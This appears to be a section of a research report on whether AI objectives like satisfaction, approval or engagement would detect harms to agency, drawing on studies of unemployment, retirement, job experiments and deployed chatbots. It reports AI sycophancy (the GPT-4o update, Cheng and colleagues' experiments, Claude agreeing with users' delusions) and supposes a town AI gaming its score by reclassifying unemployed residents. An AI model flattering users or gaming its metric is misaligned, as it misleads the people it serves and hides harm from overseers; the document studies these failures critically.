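Peter Creed and S. R. Macintyre tested both accounts on unemployed Australians, as Chan and colleagues report. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best, which supports Fryer, but status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, while social contact and regular activity did not. European research suggests that unemployed people see friends and family about as often as before, and that those who drop out of clubs and outings do so largely because they can't afford them. The Australian study surveyed people only once, so some may have felt more financial strain because they were already distressed. Experiments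 can better separate the effects of pay from those of work, and economists have run one in refugee camps.

Lottery winners show that most people want more from work than money. In studies from the United States and Sweden, 85 to 89 per cent kept working after they won. Some prizes were too small to retire on, but in one American study the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours, and winners were more likely to keep working if their job was rewarding or central to their identity. Winners also remained more satisfied with their lives, so having money and working seem to be compatible. But these winners lived among people who had jobs, and someone who stops working while others continue may lose status and company that they would keep if everyone stopped.

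### Retiring from unemployment

When unemployed people retire, others no longer expect them to work, but little else in their lives changes. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used this in *Changing Identity* to test how much of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm. They followed 696 Germans who retired after long-term unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from a job.

| Retired from | Life satisfaction before | Life satisfaction after | Change in household income |
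|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployment | 6.1 | 6.5 | +6% |
| A job | 7.2 | 7.2 | −3% |

Unemployed people became about 0.35 points more satisfied when they retired, even though their routines stayed the same and their incomes barely changed. Retirement closed about a third of the gap between them and people who had been working. The rest of the gap probably had other causes, because VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* reports that retirement returned people to the level of satisfaction they had before their last spell of unemployment. Men who were unemployed for the first time gained about 0.4 points more from retiring than men who retired from a job, after adjusting for changes in health, income and family life. The results for women were less consistent.

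Hetschko and colleagues conclude that working-age people feel they should have a job, and that retirement frees them from this expectation. That fits the findings, but the gain could have other causes. A pension is usually more secure than unemployment benefit, and retirees no longer have to satisfy an employment office. Fryer could therefore argue that some of the improvement came from being able to plan again. The analysis does, however, adjust for whether people had been looking for work.

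If the harm comes from the norm, the town's AI could raise its score by classifying its older unemployed residents as retired. This might be kind, since shame about being out of work doesn't help a man whom nobody will hire. But it would also make the score a worse guide to any harm that didn't depend on shame.

British research cited by Chan and colleagues found that unemployment harms people's psychological wellbeing less when their partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, are also out of work. In the Danish death figures, however, losing a job raised the risk of death more where unemployment was high, at least for the first few years. Jobs are harder to find in such places, so the practical damage can grow even as the stigma shrinks. The two studies come from different countries and measure different things, but an AI that relied on reported wellbeing could conclude that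 job loss harms each person less when it is widespread, even if it is then more likely to kill them.

### Contented retirees

Retirees are the strongest evidence that people can live well without paid work. Chen and Wettstein (2025) report in *A Review of Existing Measures of Retirement Well-Being* that 92 per cent of retired American households are very or moderately satisfied with their lives. Research that followed people through retirement found that about 70 per cent felt much the same afterwards, 25 per cent had a difficult period and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. However, these samples included only people who lived at least eight years after retiring, so they may have left out some who did badly.

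High satisfaction doesn't show that retirees have everything they need. Many regret not having saved more. The Center for Retirement Research, which published Chen and Wettstein's review, says that health and income are generally poor predictors of retirees' reported satisfaction, and concludes that satisfaction surveys do little to help policymakers judge whether retirees are financially secure.

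Retirement also seems to weaken people's memory and thinking. Older people with failing memories may retire sooner, so simply comparing retirees with workers would exaggerate the effect. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis dealt with this by using differences between countries' retirement policies, which affect when people stop working but don't depend on any one person's memory. They found that early retirement caused a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later studies in the United States and Britain had similar results.

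This decline is close to an unregistered harm, since retirees stay satisfied. In the town, it would matter most if the system failed and residents had to manage for themselves. But retirees might knowingly accept a small decline in exchange for twenty years of free time, so the finding doesn't show that they would be better off at work.

The evidence on how retirement affects people's sense of purpose is mixed. An older review of many studies found that retirees had slightly less sense of purpose. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, found that retirement caused a sizeable increase, mostly among people of lower socioeconomic status who had left dissatisfying jobs. A packer and a surgeon give up very different things when they retire, so the average effect may reflect the jobs people left more than life without work.

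Other activities may replace some of what work provided. Older adults who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to have greater life satisfaction, a greater sense of purpose and better cognitive health, with little further gain beyond two hours. Healthier people are probably more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may not cause all of this difference. If it causes even half, people would need far less than a full-time job to feel useful.

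### Leaving by choice and leaving under pressure

Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced to stop working, for example by an employer, an illness or the need to care for a relative. In several countries, these retirees report worse mental and physical health than people who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for income, earlier health and other life events.

The same pattern appears among mothers. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which a mother's wellbeing depended most on whether her situation matched her wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with mothers who had to work for money but would have preferred to stay at home.

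These comparisons may exaggerate the value of choice. People who enjoy retirement may come to remember it as their own decision, while those who are ill may be unhappy because of the illness. But the evidence from plant closures and forced retirement also suggests that choice matters, and the unemployed rate their lives far lower than workers do. Together, these findings are good evidence against the strongest form of the worry that an AI's objective cannot detect such harms. When people lose something they still want, their life satisfaction usually falls, and after losing work it often stays down. An AI maximising life satisfaction would therefore have a reason to let people keep their jobs or leave in their own time.

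The town's parents differ because they gave up their say over schools willingly. By the measure these studies use, they resemble people who chose to retire, most of whom do well. Anyone who thinks the parents have suffered a serious loss therefore has to explain how it differs from retirement. One possible answer is that a retired teacher who misses teaching can usually find some to do, whereas the parents may have no way to regain their say over schools.

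### Comfortable but dependent

A person can live comfortably on someone else's money and still have little power to object if the arrangement changes. In 2001, more than 60 per cent of working citizens in most Gulf states had government jobs, as did 90 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied with life than private employees, which researchers attribute to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter work. Many young Gulf citizens preferred waiting unemployed for a government job.

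After oil prices fell in 2014, Gulf governments tried to move citizens into private jobs. This was difficult because many lacked the skills and expected higher wages than private firms would pay. When people protested against cuts to subsidies on necessities, governments often restricted public debate and increased repression. Surveys taken while oil prices were high would have shown satisfied employees and given no warning of this. These events don't prove that dependence on the state caused the repression, since these countries were already undemocratic.

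Government jobs can also do lasting good. During the Depression, the US Civilian Conservation Corps hired young men for conservation work. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lifetimes, although their wages and employment hardly changed at first. An AI that judged the programme by its early results might have closed it.

Marriage provides a smaller-scale example of dependence. American women with jobs are more likely than those without to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a satisfying one. Their own income gives them the means to leave. When couples divorce after 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent, partly because many of the women had spent years out of paid work raising children.

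Two contented wives, one with no income and one with a good salary, may both rate their lives an 8. The first would be in much more trouble if her husband left or began to mistreat her, but the score measures how her life is going now, not what she could do if it went wrong. The town's residents depend on the system in a similar way, and their monthly ratings would show the harm only after something had failed.

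### A society in which nobody needs to work

The figures for unemployed people probably overstate how bad a world without work would be. They come from countries where adults are expected to have jobs, and the evidence from German retirees and British regions suggests that being out of work hurts less when that expectation is weaker. A review of 29 studies, which Chan and colleagues cite, also found that unemployment does more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. If AI replaced only some workers, the norm would probably survive, and those workers would feel its full effect.

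The figures for retirees may overstate how good a world without paid work would be. Retirees have usually spent decades building up skills, friendships and savings, and other people think they have earned their rest. Someone who had never had a job would have none of these advantages. Nobody knows whether a person can go without work from the age of 20 as happily as from 65, or whether the cognitive decline that follows retirement would begin earlier.

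Dependence could also be more dangerous than in today's examples. A wife who leaves her husband can look for a job, and a Gulf citizen can at least try to find one in the private sector. If no employer needed human workers, neither would have that option, and everyone would rely on whoever controlled the machines.

People who save enough to retire in their thirties or forties might be a better guide, because they stop working by choice with most of their adult lives ahead of them. Chan and colleagues did not review research on them, but they recommend further study. Studying these people could show whether decades of free time are good for people, but not whether it is safe to depend on someone else for everything, because they live on their own savings.

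## Controlled experiments on agency, boredom and AI assistance

People who retire at 40 differ from other people in savings, temperament and much else, so studying them can't fully show what decades of free time would do to anyone else. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose at random who gets something and who doesn't. But they can't take away a person's power over her own life to see what happens, so they have to work with smaller things, such as a decision in a laboratory game, a part-time job or access to a chatbot, usually for a short time.

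An experiment can also show whether a welfare metric moves when people gain or lose something.

### Paying to keep control

In an experiment published in 2014, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested whether people value making a decision beyond what it earns them. Each pair of participants had a principal, who started with the right to choose a project, and an agent, to whom the principal could hand that right. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for the principal to hand over the right. At that level, the principal should find keeping the right and giving it up equally attractive.

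Keeping control and handing it over are each in effect a lottery, with known payoffs and known chances. The principals later put a value on the same lotteries with no decision attached. Anyone who cared only about the money and the risk should have valued the two lotteries equally. Most principals put a higher value on the lottery from handing over control, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge. For example, if a principal valued the lottery from keeping control at $20 and the one from handing it over at $23, the right to decide was worth $3 to her.

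A system that maximised the principals' earnings would take decisions away from them sooner than they wanted and count each transfer as a gain, because income does not measure their attachment to making decisions themselves. A metric inferred from people's choices would detect that attachment, at least while they could still choose whether to delegate.

People's attachment to the right to decide may also depend on disagreement. In a similar experiment with teams, those that reached decisions smoothly often placed no measurable extra value on that right, while those that disagreed placed a very high value on it. The town's council now approves everything without debate, so its members might place little value on a power they once would have fought to keep.

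These results show that people dislike handing over a decision when they are asked to, but the experiments can't show whether anyone would still miss making it six years later, when most of the town's parents have stopped thinking about it.

### Work compared with equal cash

Jahoda and Fryer disagreed about whether unemployed people suffer mainly from losing the non-financial benefits of a job or from losing its pay. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the two by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees can't legally take jobs.

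One group got part-time work for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked round their part of the camp four times and counted what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The second group did no work but answered weekly surveys, for which they received as much money as the first group. The third group received only a small fee for the surveys.

The main outcome was an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, and people's sense of stability and of control over their lives. Compared with the third group, work raised the index by 0.21, while cash raised it by 0.06, which could easily be chance. People with work were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed, and their depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations. That effect was almost as large as the gap, before the experiment, between refugees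 who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not, which was 0.26 standard deviations.

An objective based on income would have scored the job and the cash as equally good. But people with work improved significantly on every measure in the index, including life satisfaction. Ordinary survey questions can therefore detect the effect of work even when income stays the same.

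After eight weeks, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week for no pay. Most of these would choose the unpaid work over an easier activity that paid about $2.50, which was as much as the average refugee in the study had in savings. A metric based on people's choices would therefore have detected the value of the work too.

Workers might have reported feeling better because they were grateful to the people who had hired them. This would be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Gratitude can't easily explain why the workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Hope of further work might instead explain the results, but giving some workers a certificate to help them find jobs made no measurable difference to their wellbeing.

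The best-supported explanation for why the job helped is that workers felt more valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the company of others or a shared purpose mattered, so only some of the benefits Jahoda attributed to jobs seem to explain the effect. If feeling valuable is what helps, something other than a job might provide it.

The effect may not be the same size in a comfortable town. At the start, 78 per cent of the refugees screened positive for depression, only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month, and they spent an average of eight hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other places. The refugees also wanted work, whereas the town's parents no longer want a say over schools.

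Even if the effect carried over, it might not show up in the town's average. A loss of 0.21 standard deviations is about 0.4 points on a life satisfaction scale like the one Fabian's respondents used. If 1,000 of the town's 20,000 adults lost that much, the average would fall by 0.02. The smallest change the town can reliably detect when everyone answers is 0.035.

### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

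A well-known 2014 experiment seems to show that people find having nothing to do almost unbearable. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues gave 55 students a mild electric shock, and 42 said they would pay not to feel it again. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone in a bare room. They were told to entertain themselves with their thoughts, but they could press a button to repeat the shock. Eighteen of the 42 pressed it at least once, including one who pressed it 190 times. Wilson's team concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred pain.

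In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) re-examined the data and disagreed. The students had rated the time as "somewhat enjoyable" on average, and those who shocked themselves had enjoyed it about as much as those who didn't. They had also rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. Asked why they had pressed the button, 14 of the 18 gave some form of curiosity as a reason and four mentioned boredom.

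Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they had begun with a hypothesis much like their critics' and had been surprised by the results. People did not enjoy their own thoughts very much, even when they had time to choose the topics beforehand. That may be so, but it is a much weaker claim than that people prefer pain to their own thoughts.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested the two explanations in four experiments with 254 people. They set the shock at a level each person found slightly painful, probably stronger than in the original study. Most people in every experiment still shocked themselves.

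In the first experiment, people could choose between a mild shock, a familiar one, a strong one and one of random strength. Most tried all four, though anyone who only wanted to escape their thoughts should have chosen the mild one. In another experiment, people also had a button that gave no shock, and a large majority still shocked themselves. In the last experiment, the researchers prompted some people with pleasant thoughts and others with unpleasant ones, and the share who pressed the button did not differ significantly between the two groups.

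People also pressed the button most in the first few minutes and less as time went on. If growing boredom had driven them, they should have pressed it more towards the end. Boredom may still have played some part, because people who were more bored gave themselves more shocks in the first experiment, though that link did not appear in the other three.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence that idleness makes people miserable, and better evidence that people seek out new experiences, even unpleasant ones. An AI that maximised how pleasant each moment felt on average would give no credit for that seeking, so it might remove the shock button and measure no loss. An AI that inferred welfare from behaviour would make the opposite mistake by treating 190 presses as strong demand for electric shocks, whether the motive was curiosity, boredom or a test of endurance.

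These experiments are weak evidence about a lifetime with little to do, because fifteen minutes of boredom is over before anyone has to find a new way to live.

### When people use something they wish did not exist

Metrics based on choices have done fairly well so far, because they would have detected the value of both control and work. But they can fail badly when one person's choice depends on what everyone else is doing.

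Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students for the smallest payment they would accept to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers could then make some of them a randomly chosen offer of real money. The offer took effect only if it met the student's stated price, so misstating that price could only hurt the student.

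The researchers estimated the monetary value students placed on three situations. In the first, the student quit while everyone else stayed on the platform. In the second, the student quit knowing that the other participants at the same university had also been offered money to quit. In the third, the student and all the other participants at the university quit together. The table shows the averages for each platform's users.

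| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when others have been asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid to get rid of their platform for everyone. The first row alone doesn't show this, because it implies that TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users.

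The results fit together because quitting alone means being left out. A student's price for quitting alone is the value of living with the platform minus the value of being without it while others still have it. For TikTok, the first of these is −$24, so the second must be −$79:

55 = −24 − (−79).

By the same reasoning, being left out of Instagram costs its users about $53. The platform can therefore make itself more valuable to each user by making life worse for anyone who leaves. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that fear of missing out was the most common main reason people gave for using a platform they wished would disappear. Among those people, 76 per cent gave this reason for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok.

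Measuring time spent on the platforms would have missed the problem for the same reason as measuring willingness to pay. Asking people directly would have caught it, since 58 per cent of all the participants in the Instagram survey said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Measuring life satisfaction might also have missed it. If TikTok makes every student slightly less satisfied, a survey would show the loss only by comparing them with similar students at a university without TikTok, and there may no longer be such a university.

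A general dislike of technology companies might also explain why the students would pay for a world without the platforms. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, people put a large positive value on the apps' existence. Another doubt is that only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants in the Instagram survey also thought there was only about a 45 per cent chance that the mass deactivation would happen, but Bursztyn and colleagues found that people who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platforms. Finally, the results measure what students want, and students could be wrong about how much they would enjoy a month without TikTok.

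Letting any parent opt out of the system might not show the town whether parents miss choosing schools. A mother who opted out alone might get only the places left over after the system had placed everyone else's children. If she declined to opt out, that would show only that she didn't want to be the exception. The town would also have to ask whether parents would prefer that everyone chose.

### Better work, then less interest in it

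Experiments with AI assistants resemble the town more closely, because the assistant takes over something people used to do for themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people in total, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. According to Fortune (2025), the tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone.

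People produced better work with ChatGPT, but the improvement disappeared when they worked alone again. Their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) then fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, but their sense of control increased.

A measure of output would have shown only the improvement. A measure of how much control people felt would also have looked favourable on the second task, because people felt more in control while they became more bored. An AI that relied on that measure alone to protect agency would have missed the loss of interest.

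The fall in motivation may come mainly from contrast. Writing an email yourself seems duller when you have just watched a machine write a good one in seconds. The loss appears when people stop using the assistant, so someone who always had it might never feel it. This would still be a problem in the town, because residents would discover how little they wanted to do things for themselves only when the system failed.

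The amount of work the assistant takes over also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that when people play a passive role early in creative writing, their satisfaction and the quality of their work can suffer. Good writers may be affected more than weak ones. Here a satisfaction survey would detect the problem, and a measure of quality might too, so a firm that maximised either would have some reason to leave the creative part to its staff.

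### Advice that users rate highly

Satisfaction is a much worse guide when people like being told that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. They first tested 11 AI models on posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

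They then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people described a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. The table compares the responses of people who got flattery with those of people who didn't.

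| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +9% | +9% |

People who got flattery also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering version would therefore have scored higher on any objective built from users' ratings, trust or return visits, which is a problem for developers who train chatbots on approval ratings.

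This is a case of omission, because the friend or partner on the other side of the quarrel doesn't rate the conversation. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. A life satisfaction survey of the whole town would include both people, and their scores would presumably fall if the relationship ended, but nothing in the data would connect the fall to a pleasant conversation some months earlier.

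The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a disagreeing one, not with having no chatbot at all, so some of the difference could have come from the disagreeing chatbot making people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. In the second experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous quarrels, and some of those people may have been right not to apologise. People also reported only what they intended to do, immediately after the conversation. The finding about ratings is firmer, because it concerns what a chatbot company would measure at the end of a chat.

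### Two weeks without AI assistants

Wu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each observed people for one short session. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, and randomly assigned 306 of them to spend 14 days without AI assistants and 319 to spend one day without them.

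About 84 per cent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 websites that offer AI assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

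| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10* | −0.16* |
| Social support | +0.10* | Not reported |
| In-person contact | +0.18* | Not reported |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Not reported |
| Emotional state | Not significant | +0.08 |
| General psychological wellbeing | Not significant | +0.07 |
| Competence | Not significant at the end | +0.18* |
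| Autonomy | Not significant at the end | +0.18* |

People who went without AI became less lonely, saw more people, and worked about as long as the others. In written answers, 7.7 per cent described asking someone for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. About 42 per cent noticed little or no change in their social lives.

The same could happen in the town, where the system has replaced many of the meetings between residents. An AI that maximised mood or general wellbeing would have had no clear signal of this, but a question about loneliness detected it.

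General wellbeing and emotional state could each have improved by as much as loneliness did. At the later follow-up, the plausible range for general wellbeing runs from a slight fall to a gain of about 0.19, and the range for emotional state goes a little higher. The wellbeing questions were too imprecise to detect a change in a sample of this size, so the experiment doesn't show that wellbeing stayed the same or that these questions could never detect a change.

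The effect on loneliness is also small, at about 0.10. During the two weeks, a person of average loneliness would have moved to about the 46th percentile. The researchers chose their sample size to detect effects three times as large (0.3). The plausible range for the loneliness effect runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, and estimates that are only just significant tend to be too high, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.10.

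A small average shift can still matter when it affects everyone. Suppose a tenth of the town's adults, 2,000 people, are severely lonely, and loneliness follows a bell curve. If AI made everyone 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, about 370 more people would become severely lonely.

Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have guessed that the researchers expected their social lives to improve. Giving the comparison group one day without AI was meant to reduce this problem, but participants still knew whether they were giving it up for one day or 14. However, a general wish to please the researchers should also have raised reported mood and wellbeing, and neither changed significantly. Questions about loneliness and socialising may still have prompted people to go out more, especially in the 14-day group, who had more free attention to act on the prompt.

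Differences in payment and drop-out also make the result less certain. People in the 14-day group received up to $80 for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. About 86 per cent of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the longer break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the difference in drop-out and got estimates of similar size. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 19 per cent had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which would make the measured effect too small.

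The later improvement in competence and autonomy is the most interesting result for the question of agency, and one of the least certain. Both measures concern how people feel, not what they can do. A delay would make sense if people need time to notice that they can manage without help, or if they notice only when the assistant returns and they need it less. But only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up, and the result for autonomy was barely significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. If the delay is real, an AI that measured autonomy on the last day of a trial would have found no change.

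### Weeks compared with years

The refugees worked for eight weeks and the ChatGPT users stopped using it for two, but the town's system has run for six years. Multiplying the short-term effects to cover six years doesn't work. In Zhao and colleagues' daily surveys, the gap between the groups in the number of people they met grew by 0.014 standard deviations a day. At that rate it would exceed 5 standard deviations within a year, which is absurd, so the growth must level off.

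Some evidence suggests that effects build up with use. When people stopped using ChatGPT, those who had held an account for longer became less lonely compared with newer users. The amount of time they had spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. But early users may differ from later ones in other ways, and the experiment did not randomly assign when people signed up.

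Short trials probably overstate some harms and understate others. A two-month trial of the town's placement system would have recorded a mother's early distress at losing her say over schools but not her later recovery. It would probably have missed the loss of skills, which happens more slowly. A parent who stopped comparing schools two months ago can still do it, but after ten years would have as much trouble as anyone managing alone.

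## Observation of AI systems in use

Companies already run AI systems for hundreds of millions of people, often for years, and keep records of what happens. Recommendation algorithms mostly maximise engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent, and developers train chatbots partly on users' approval. None of these systems maximises welfare, and their objectives are cruder than the town's satisfaction score, but researchers can check whether pursuing them has already harmed people in ways the objectives don't measure.

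### Engagement and what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with those in a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The algorithm favoured emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

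The comparison with the newest-first feed makes this stronger evidence than a survey of Twitter users would be. Users who complained about hostile tweets in a survey might have seen them because of the accounts they chose to follow, whereas the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of those choices. But the audit measured people's reactions to tweets, so it can't show how years of reading them affected anyone's life.

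Milli and colleagues also explored ranking tweets by what users say they want. This reduced the angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have shown people more of what they already believed. A user might be delighted with such a feed and gradually lose track of what her opponents think. The town is more likely to have this problem than the problem of hostile content, because its objective already relies on what residents say.

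### A flattering update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which compare users given the new version with users who still have the old one. According to the newsletter Interconnects, these tests measured how long people used the model and whether they gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it.

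Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, as some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluations that specifically tracked sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and went ahead with the release.

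OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the same source, so even a small change in its manner affected many conversations.

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so it provides evidence about cause and effect. OpenAI's problem was that its tests measured short-term approval, which the update did improve. A randomised trial of the town's AI would have the same weakness if it compared only satisfaction scores.

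Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its test results over its expert testers' misgivings. That is easier to see in hindsight, since testers may have vague misgivings about many updates that turn out to be harmless. One episode isn't enough to tell how often they are right, but it does show that people can notice a problem that doesn't appear in a large set of favourable measurements.

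Flattery this heavy was easy to recognise once millions of people had seen it, which helps explain the quick withdrawal. A milder version that made each user only slightly more certain of being right might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a harm closer to the loss of agency. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

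They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

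Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each conversation's potential for each of three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
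|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

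The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, so the overall average understates the risk for people who ask Claude about their relationships.

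Claude distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with users and less often by making things up. Some people described ordinary coincidences as proof that someone was watching them, and Claude agreed. In other conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, apparently sent Claude's wording unchanged and came back for the next message. Some later regretted sending the messages, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring complaint.

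The figures for actual distortion are probably too low. Someone who regrets a message a week later has no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so they did not yet see anything to regret.

Classification errors make the rates less certain, so the results are better read as rough orders of magnitude. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard for such a rare outcome. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the measured rate of severe belief distortion. The initial screening also caused some undercounting, because it discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

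### People who want to defer

Potential for disempowerment can exist without harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, someone might ask Claude to write a difficult letter, recognise her own feelings in it and send it without any loss.

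They also stress that neither deferring to someone else nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go. By their definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

By this definition, many of the town's parents are not disempowered. Suppose a mother knows how the system places children, shares its priorities and likes the school it chose. Her beliefs are accurate and the outcome fits her values, but she still has no power to choose a different school. Sharma and colleagues treat people's exclusion from the economy and culture as a separate, more permanent kind of disempowerment, which single conversations can't reveal. The low rates they found are therefore no reassurance about the town's main loss.

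### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

To find out whether users approve of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

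The ratings differed more when there were signs that the distortion had happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, but the share was substantially lower where users had acted or judged against their own values. The lower share is partly a result of the method, since the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs. It also fits how approval works as an objective, because users can mark the chatbot down for a mistake they have recognised by the time they rate it, but may reward the chatbot if they haven't.

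The comparison can't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. People who seek reassurance may also rate more generously. For flattery, at least, experiments by Cheng and colleagues support a causal explanation.

Sharma and colleagues accept that the thumbs-up ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, a chatbot that kept handing decisions back would frustrate people for the sake of a value they don't share. This is the same dispute as the one over adaptive preferences, and counting ratings won't settle it.

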